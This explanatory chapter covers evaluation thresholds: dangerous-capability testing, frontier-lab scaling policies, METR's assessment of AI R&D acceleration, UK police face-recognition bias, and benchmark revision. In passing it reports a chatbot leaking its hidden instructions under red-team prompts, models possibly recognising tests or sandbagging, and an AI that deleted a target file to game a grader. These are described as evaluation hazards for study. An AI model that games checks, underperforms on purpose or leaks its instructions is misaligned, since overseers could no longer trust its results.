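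Paul and Nandy tried their software on two products, a high-risk chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and a lower-risk marketing tool. They attacked the chatbot with 200 test prompts. It revealed its hidden instructions in 23% of cases and gave prohibited advice in 8%. They report that both rates broke the threshold, but they don't publish the floor, the claimed level or the tolerated loss for the chatbot, so readers can't check the verdict or dispute the numbers behind it.

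Across both products, the software found all 12 problems that a manual audit had found, and for the chatbot it cut the work from 72 hours to 18. That would help a small firm. But most of the problems were missing tests, records or human review, which an audit against a purely procedural standard could also find. The trial therefore supports the claim that software can automate an audit more strongly than the claim that providers will declare sensible thresholds.

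The two compromises can work together, with a sectoral profile setting the minimum and providers competing above it. Medicine could probably do this soonest. Hiring and credit scoring have less to build on, although their duties begin eight months earlier. If the accuracy standard isn't ready by 2 December 2027, or sets no minimum, their providers will declare accuracy levels without a minimum to meet. An authority that considers a level too low will then have to persuade a court that it isn't "appropriate".

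## Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, often called frontier models, test for abilities they don't want to give users, such as breaking into a power station's network. A high score on these tests is a bad result, because reaching a capability threshold obliges the developer to add safeguards or stop.

A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability can prove less than an ordinary performance test. One genuine success shows that the model has the capability, but a failure could also result from weak elicitation or from the model recognising the test. The developer also has less incentive to seek the best score. A company that sells melanoma software will try hard to get the highest score it can, while a company that wants to release a chatbot has a reason to stop trying once the chatbot has failed.

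### Risk, capability and compute

A threshold can apply to the harm itself, to what a model can do, or to the amount of computation used to train it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these risk, capability and compute thresholds. Each is a value set in advance, above which a developer needs extra safety measures.

A risk threshold is the most direct kind because it limits the likelihood and severity of harm, but it is very hard to apply. Suppose a government accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables a mass poisoning, and that ten groups a year attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 10,000. Even if the groups had no chance without the model, a tester would need about 30,000 simulated attempts without a success to show that the model meets this limit, by the rule of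 three. The real number of groups is also unknown. Koessler and colleagues argue that a capability threshold can trigger safety measures instead.

A compute threshold is the easiest to check, because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can argue successfully that it doesn't. The provider must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. A common approximation is:

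operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the tokens to 20 trillion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

Neither figure measures what the model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute as most useful for initially selecting models that need closer evaluation, because better data, optimisation and architecture can all make a model more capable without more compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, in three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many, well below the threshold.

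### Ruling a capability out

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps in this argument with a hypothetical cybersecurity example, in which an official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help people attack critical infrastructure.

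She first decides how she will use the results. Experts will analyse them for her, and she cares only about the coming year and her own state. She then defines a threat model, which describes who might do what with the system. She is worried about insiders, specifically software developers who work at a power station or a waterworks and have no training in hacking. They can already program and know the network, so help with either would add little. They don't know how to move from one computer to another inside the network while running malicious code, which specialists call lateral movement, so she tests the system for this ability. Finally, she sets the threshold, which the system crosses if, in 10% of attempts, it writes code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server.

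Whether a 10% threshold is strict depends on the network's defences. An insider who gets ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, but he gets only one attempt if his first failure sets off an alarm. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest testing against the security products that infrastructure in the official's state actually uses, or will use within the year.

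If the system fails every trial, the tester needs 29 trials to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 10%, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But attackers may find better prompts than the tester did, and the developer may improve the system before the next test. If each could double the success rate, the tester has to show that today's rate is below 2.5%, which takes 119 trials without a success. The gap between 2.5% and 10% is a safety margin. It resembles a guard band but also covers things the laboratory can't measure, so its width is partly a guess.

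Repeated failure on a hard task can also hide progress. If an attack takes five steps, a model that manages each step 40% of the time completes only 1% of attacks. At 60% per step it completes 8%, and at 80% it completes 33%. Counting only completed attacks would show almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. Evaluators can detect progress toward the threshold earlier by scoring each step separately and adding tasks that are easier than the threshold. Step scores also matter when the concern is a model that helps a person, because the person can do the steps the model fails.

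Testers can't have a model help make a real biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability should be able to do, such as answering a set of questions about virology. If a well-prompted model fails, it presumably can't guide a novice through making a virus. A pass is much less informative, because answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. After a pass, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the ability, and has to rely on safeguards or on experts' judgement of how far the model is from having it.

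Proxy tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. According to Gekker and colleagues, several teams have tested models on challenges from CSAW, a hacking competition, but some of these are general programming puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, and solving them does not indicate that a model is dangerous. Testers often cut off internet access for safety, but a real attacker would have it, so the model may seem less capable in tests than it would be in an attack.

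### Agreeing on the threshold before seeing the results

Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold while the test is being designed, and to define it clearly enough that experts who later see the results will reach the same verdict. ILAC, the laboratory accreditation body, expects much the same when a laboratory and its customer choose a decision rule. If nobody has fixed a threshold and the system succeeds in 12 attacks out of 100, a developer that is eager to release it can set the threshold at 15% after seeing the result.

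The rule needs an exception for faulty tests. Gekker and colleagues describe a case in which an AI system had to produce output identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and scored almost perfectly. Acting on that score would make no sense, even if people had agreed beforehand to act on the result. But a developer will search much harder for faults when a result delays a release than when it permits one. The agreement should therefore state who may throw out a result, and require an equally thorough search for faults when the score is low enough to permit release.

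A threshold agreed early can still be wrong. The 10% in the example is a working assumption that wasn't derived from anything, and the official may later learn that insiders usually get several attempts. Tightening the threshold late might cause a few weeks' delay, while loosening it late could lead to the loss of a power station. So it seems reasonable to apply a stricter threshold immediately and a looser one only to the next model.

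A threshold doesn't help if people agree on its wording but disagree about what would meet it, and this is a real risk with the thresholds that AI companies have published.

### The companies' frameworks and the EU code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes which abilities call for stronger safeguards. All three include the ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up work on its successors leaves less time to make them safe. The table compares how these frameworks and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI address this ability.

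| Document | Threshold for AI research | Measurable part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | A model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress to which AI contributes substantially | The pace, once somebody has chosen an index and a baseline | Anthropic; outside reviewers comment |
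| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The fifth, if people agree on what a generation is | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, or a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Early-warning tests, which have their own alert thresholds | Internal councils |
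| EU code, safety chapter (July 2025) | None in common; each provider defines its own tiers | The tiers, which the code requires to be measurable | The provider, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

The thresholds for weapons are also mostly prose. *AI and Biological Risk* describes how OpenAI checks whether its models have reached High or Critical capability. In the 2025 framework, High for biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Someone has to decide how much help is meaningful, perhaps by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. That comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. Marginal risk, like a non-inferiority margin, can add up from one model to the next.

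Signing the EU code is voluntary. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, so the 10²⁵ threshold initially determines which models fall under it. A signatory must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Its evaluations must draw out as much ability as a realistic misuser could, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. For each risk, the signatory must define capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and other uncertainties. The code thus requires most of the steps in the ruling-out argument. But each provider sets its own tiers, and two companies could set very different ones.

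Anthropic used to attach firmer consequences to crossing a threshold. Its first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but gave no number for this safety margin. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework, replaced that text in February 2026 and separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic says of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

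### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

Readers of version 3.0 found the threshold for AI research unclear, so in April Anthropic issued version 3.1 with a clearer definition. According to Zinner's summary of the current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. It compares this pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI helped much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

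In the first outside check on the evidence, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but did not accept the report's argument for it. The report relied on a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a no.

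In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate. METR saw a private version of the August report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is less than 2, but the difference is not very informative because nobody can measure research progress to within 0.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk low but thought that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

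#### What METR found

Between August and late October, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for a broader study, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in an Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The main figures below are those Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

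| Quantity | METR's figure |
|---|---|
| Rise in an index of benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team, on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Share of the increase due to AI by October 2026 | About 80%, a subjective estimate |
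| Staff's own view of how much faster they work | About 12 times, from informal polls |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It was less sure that the gains extend to messy work that no program can grade. Anthropic's progress had also been slow before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it was.

The verdict also depends on the baseline. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2. The pace therefore rose by a factor of 2 compared with the company's own past, but is about 1.7 times what it would be today without AI (2 divided by 1.2). The policy mentions both comparisons.

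The 12 in the last row measures something else. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how it could be compatible with a factor of 2. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 once the easiest ideas have gone. The model is very simple, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, so the rough match with the 12 proves little. But the calculation shows that a threshold of "researchers work twice as fast" would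 be far lower than one of "progress doubles". OpenAI's High level, which is about how useful an assistant is, looks closer to the first kind.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She read the public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

#### The missing evidence and the announcement

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which may well be true, but METR wrote that readers must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the study at all and backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena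 the redacted evidence.

The company gave its own verdict in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, which had to list the risks. In early November, it warned there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold. It based this judgement on its general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The day before, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner observes that these statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

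Companies have good reason to act on expectations. When a benchmark trend bends upwards, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for the trend will always be late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR couldn't share the forecasts for future models, and the prospectus didn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

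It was also unclear what the announcement would change. The policy describes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, but Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Vague thresholds and short-lived ones

A critic could argue from this that such thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. A promise to act at a threshold constrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company has reached it. Here the company chooses the measure of progress, the baseline and what counts as a substantial part. METR had better access than any outsider before it, yet its alternative estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which is consistent with the threshold being met or not met. Anthropic did declare the threshold met, so vague wording doesn't always favour the company,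 but a company could have used the same data to defend staying silent.

The usual objection to precise thresholds is that they don't last. Anthropic's task-based tests were precise, but they began to saturate before they could settle the question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports the same difficulty with publicly available models, whose research abilities are getting harder to measure as those abilities improve. If a company had set its threshold at solving half of some set of programming tasks, its models might have passed it long before they changed the pace of research. The company would then have had to either impose costly safeguards for no reason or ignore its own rule.

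Standards committees have the same problem with numbers that go out of date, and a remedy like the revisable annex would work here too. A company could keep the prose as the definition of what it fears and attach a dated measure to it, with a decision rule, to be replaced when the tests wear out. The rule can be exact even when the measurement isn't. METR's main estimate, 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, gives different verdicts under different rules:

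| Decision rule for a factor of 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Crossed if the whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed if the estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | Crossed |

The last rule makes the most sense for a dangerous ability because it requires the company to show that the threshold has not been crossed. Like guarded acceptance, it also gives the company a reason to pay for better measurements. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed based on METR's figures, without any forecast about future models.

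## How thresholds are revised

Revising a standard's threshold can change whether a system passes, even if the system itself stays the same. If a new edition raises the required sensitivity from 90% to 95%, melanoma software with a sensitivity of 92% passes under the old edition and fails under the new one. Changing the software's operating threshold also affects users, because the software may call the same mole suspicious before the change and harmless after it.

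People revise thresholds for four main reasons. New evidence may show that the old value allows more harm than anyone realised. Systems may improve until nearly all of them pass. Makers may learn to raise the score without improving the product. Or the people who use the system may find the threshold a nuisance. In autumn 2024, British police chiefs raised a face-recognition threshold because of evidence of harm, then reversed the change the following month after users complained.

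### The police database search

British police forces share the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a security camera, can search these photographs with software from Cognitec. The software scores how similar each face is to the suspect's and lists those that score above an operating threshold. A trained operator looks through the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month and describes the results as intelligence, not evidence.

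The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test police facial recognition software. According to internal police documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

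At 25,000 searches a month, that drop would mean about 10,500 fewer searches that return a possible match. But a lower threshold returns more incorrect matches as well as more correct ones, and the reported figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The police could have estimated this by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the culprit appeared only at the lower one.

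### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The testers searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database also contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, where the software should have found it, but not in another 3,914, where the software should have returned no match.

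With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. However, a search with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the person isn't in the database. Raising the threshold removes these false matches at the cost of some correct ones:

| Operating threshold | Finds a person who is in the database | Returns somebody when the person isn't in it | Extra false matches per extra correct match, compared with the row above |
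|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 65 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes equal numbers of both kinds of search. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds almost no wrong faces. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 is worthwhile only if finding one more suspect justifies showing an officer 65 more wrong faces.

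The false matches were also very unevenly spread:

| Group | Correct matches at 0.90 | False matches at 0.85 | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
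| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people overall, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. By age, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. Wilding and Boffey report that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the figure for white women is as large as the figure itself, as it would be if there had been only one false match. But the gap between white volunteers and the Asian and Black volunteers is far too large to be due to chance.

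A false match can make a suspect of someone whose photograph is in the database. Most false matches belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture, so the risk to each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results for a set of search pictures that matched the demographic make-up of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would then account for 9% of the false top matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests.

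These rates may be too favourable for real searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and a blurred still from a security camera gives a true match a lower score. A high threshold would therefore miss more correct matches in practice than in the test, which partly supports the forces' complaint. However, the real database is about a hundred times larger, so each search is much more likely to find a similar-looking stranger.

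### The official replies and the delayed replacement

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. It may be about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office summary gives a success rate of "over 99%" at the operational setting when the person is in the database, and on the laboratory's images the software reached 99% only at thresholds in that range, where the gaps between groups are wide.

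The Home Office published the test in December 2025 and replied that trained staff check every match by eye. It had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the police had reissued their guidance on these checks. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The association of elected police commissioners, the APCC (2025), accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but called this "more by luck than design". Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

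The police were also running old software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database used version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and quotes the vendor as saying its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. An update might have reduced false matches while losing fewer correct ones than a higher threshold would.

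The inspectorate's findings in 2026 weakened the argument that human checks make up for a low threshold. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that sells face-comparison software, inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and that forces didn't always record their searches. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold went up in 2024, although searches may not have been counted the same way for both figures.

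In November 2026, the government promised new laws in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police technology will have to undergo independent tests for bias, and a new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The replacement algorithm, which the Home Office had planned to try out in early 2026, will reach forces "from next year".

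The Home Office now describes the new algorithm as "without bias". In its 2025 summary it was more careful, writing that police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old algorithm had such settings too. At 0.85, the differences in false matches between groups were not statistically significant, and at 0.90 there were no false matches. The police had tried a stricter setting and abandoned it, so a new algorithm will need a rule about who may change its threshold.

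### Live face recognition in London

Police also use face recognition live, using cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police raised its threshold for this from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024 and has kept it there. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that NPL recommends 0.64 and South Wales Police uses the same value, lowering it only "with a full rationale". The live software comes from another company, NEC, whose scores aren't comparable with Cognitec's, so 0.64 isn't necessarily more lenient than 0.80.

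The Metropolitan Police publishes the threshold for every deployment, so outsiders would notice if the force went back to 0.6. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records, for example, that on 6 January the system in Ilford captured about 18,285 faces, compared them with a watchlist of 16,843 people at a minimum threshold of 0.64, and raised 12 alerts, all correct.

In 2024–25, 2,067 of the live system's 2,077 alerts were correct, according to a briefing from UK Parliament POST, which advises members on science. The briefing gives the threshold as 0.6, although the force had moved to 0.64 by then.

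BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist may explain some of the imbalance, but a test that found no significant difference between groups doesn't rule out a small one, so the force should keep counting errors by group after it has changed the threshold.

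The different consequences of an error may help explain why one revision lasted and the other didn't. A false alert in the street leads an officer to stop an innocent person, who can complain, film the encounter or sue. A false match in a database search shows the officer the wrong person's face, and that person may never find out. The officer does notice when a search returns nothing, so complaints from users are useful evidence about missed matches but poor evidence about false ones. A body that listens only to users will tend to set the threshold too low.

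### When everybody passes

Thresholds and tests can also become outdated as systems improve. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best systems from each other.

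Whether saturation is a reason to raise a threshold depends on where the threshold came from. In the earlier dosage example, the 90% pass mark came from a tolerable rate of hospital admissions. If every chatbot now scores 99%, the standard has succeeded, and raising the threshold to 99.5% would need a new argument about harm. A threshold based on the state of the art is supposed to rise as systems improve, so saturation is a reason to raise it.

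Benchmark makers usually respond to rising scores by replacing the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by Phan and colleagues (2025), introduced a test of expert knowledge on which the best model then scored 8%. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The test's makers have also issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October. These two scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the models, the tools or the questions, so a threshold of 70% on the old set has no obvious equivalent on the new one.

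### When makers aim at the metric

Scores can also rise without any improvement in the product. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later, shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

If the council judged the police database search by the share of searches that return a possible match, any force could reach 100% by removing the threshold.

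Raising an acceptance threshold doesn't stop developers from gaming a test, and may make the problem worse. Suppose one chatbot would give acceptable answers to 93% of new questions and scores 93% on the official test. A second would give acceptable answers to only 86% of new questions, but it scores 96% on the test because its maker trained it on very similar questions. If the committee responds to rising scores by raising the pass mark from 90% to 95%, the second chatbot will pass and the first will fail, even though the first is better at answering new questions.

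Before revising a test or its threshold, a committee needs to know why scores have gone up. It can test the same systems on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the scores stay high, the systems have improved. If the scores drop, as they did when researchers tried new problems in the style of GSM8K, the committee should replace the questions or the metric and keep the threshold.

### Keeping scores comparable between versions

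Exam boards replace their questions every year and still need a pass to mean the same thing. They do it by equating, a calculation that converts scores on one version of a test into scores on another. A common design puts some of the same questions, called anchor items, into both versions. In this example, 20 of the 100 questions are shared:

| | Average on the 20 shared questions | Average on the whole test |
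|---|---|---|
| Last year's pupils, old version | 14 | 70 |
| This year's pupils, new version | 15 | 66 |

The shared questions suggest that this year's pupils are slightly better. One more correct answer in 20 corresponds to five more in 100, so they would have averaged about 75 on the old version. They averaged 66 on the new one, which must therefore be about 9 points harder. If the old pass mark was 80, the new one should be 71. Exam boards use more elaborate versions of this method, which also allow for the spread of scores or estimate the difficulty of each question separately.

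The method fails if the anchor items leak. Suppose this year's pupils are no better than last year's and got the extra mark because some of them had seen a shared question. They would have averaged 70 on the old version, so the new version is only 4 points harder and the right pass mark is 76. The board would have set it 5 points too low. Anchor items for an AI test have to stay secret because contamination can cause the same error.

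AI testers can run the same old models on both versions of a benchmark and see how far their scores move, which exam boards can't do with last year's pupils. This works only if companies still offer those models and the scores aren't all close to 100%. Most benchmark makers don't use such results to convert scores between versions. Epoch AI does something close to this in its Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on a common scale by using models tested on several of them. A safety benchmark such as AILuminate could use its reference system in the same way. If that system's violation rate rises from 2% to 3% when the prompts change, the new prompts are harder.

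### How standards bodies revise

Standards bodies have procedures for changing a rule that people already rely on. ISO reviews each international standard at least every five years, and its members vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A contract or law can cite a standard with or without the year of its edition. A dated reference, such as ISO/IEC 17025:2017, means that edition only, so a later revision doesn't change what the contract or law requires. An undated reference means the latest edition, so a revision can change the requirements even if the text of the contract or law stays the same.

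The date of a standard is easy to get wrong. The NPL report on the police software states that its method follows ISO/IEC 19795-2, on biometric testing, but dates the standard 2015 in the methods chapter and 2007 in the bibliography.

A transition period gives companies time to adapt to a new edition of a standard. Organisations certified under the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had three years to move to the 2022 edition. In the EU, a new edition of a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission can let the old edition continue to create that presumption for a time afterwards.

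This process is slow, and the European committees have shortened it for AI. A European standard normally goes through a public comment stage, called the Enquiry, and then a Formal Vote. Under measures that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025, an AI standard that does well enough at the Enquiry can skip the Formal Vote. The committee then saves the comments for the next version, which it will start preparing as soon as the first is published.

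This gets a standard into use sooner, and a company with no standard at all may prefer a flawed one. But the first edition can leave known objections unanswered. If somebody points out during the Enquiry that a test method misses failures on dark skin, products may gain a presumption of conformity under that method before the committee fixes it. A company that passes the first edition must also expect a second soon, so the transition period will matter more than usual.

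### Making a revision credible

A revision looks suspicious when the people who gain from it make it after seeing the results. The simplest protection is a rule, set beforehand, for what will trigger a review, such as a given number of confirmed false matches or a year in which every product passes. The rule should also name who decides. In the police case, the forces that wanted more leads could press for a lower threshold, while the people in the database didn't know anyone was discussing it. The body that decides should hear from both groups, or at least from somebody independent who speaks for the people in the database.

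Raising a threshold and lowering it need different rules. A police force can raise a threshold as soon as it discovers a danger, because if it is wrong, it loses some leads for a few weeks. Lowering the threshold again should require new evidence about the errors that justified raising it. The forces' complaint was evidence of lost leads, but it didn't show that false matches were less frequent or less unequal than the laboratory had found.

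Whoever revises a threshold should publish the old value, the new value and the date, and include all three with later results, so that readers don't mistake a change in the threshold for a change in the system. The notice also has to cover changes to a threshold's definition or to whether it is binding, since either can matter more than a few percentage points. For example, China's standard for generative AI kept its percentages in 2025 but made most of them non-binding, and Anthropic has rewritten the definitions behind its capability thresholds.

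Finally, the notice should give results for each affected group at both thresholds, using the same data. NPL's figures would have been enough to write such a notice for the police. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 would find 21 more people in every 1,000 searches for somebody who is in the database. In every 1,000 searches for somebody who isn't, the number that return a wrong face would rise from 2 to 131. For searches for Black women, it would rise from 12 to 385.

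## Why a pass can expire after release

British police changed the results of their face searches by moving a threshold while the software stayed the same. Results can also change when the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a chatbot passes a test in March: 92% of its answers are acceptable, and the test requires 90%. By June, its maker has retrained it and its customers have started asking about other things, so nobody knows whether it still meets the 90% threshold.

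### Six kinds of change

A provider can change a model's weights by training it further or replacing it. It can also change the model's tools, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), or the programs and chips that run it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several changes that a released model can undergo, including quantisation, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely. Some systems also keep learning from new cases. Drift comes from changes outside the system, when its inputs change or its users adapt to it.

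| What changes | Example | Does the provider know? | Would repeating the original test show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A company retrains its chatbot | Yes | Only if the test covers the behaviour that changed |
| Instructions and tools | A new line in the system prompt asks for shorter answers | Yes | Only if the laboratory tests the whole product |
| Serving software | Quantisation, or a fault that sends requests to the wrong server | Of deliberate changes, yes; of faults, often not | Large effects, yes; rare faults, probably not |
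| Continued learning | A hospital's model updates itself on new patients | That it is learning, yes; what it has learned, not necessarily | Often, if the laboratory repeats the test after each update |
| Inputs | A pandemic changes who is in hospital | Only if it collects data from real use | No |
| Users | People start to ask a chatbot for personal advice | Partly, from usage data | No |

"Provider" here means the company that runs the system. A firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed until the chatbot starts to behave differently.

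Repeating the original test can't reveal drift because the test still contains the old inputs. The chatbot may score 92% on the March questions for years while doing much worse on the questions people now ask.

### New versions of a model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same prompts to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, dated March and June 2023. These are some of their results:

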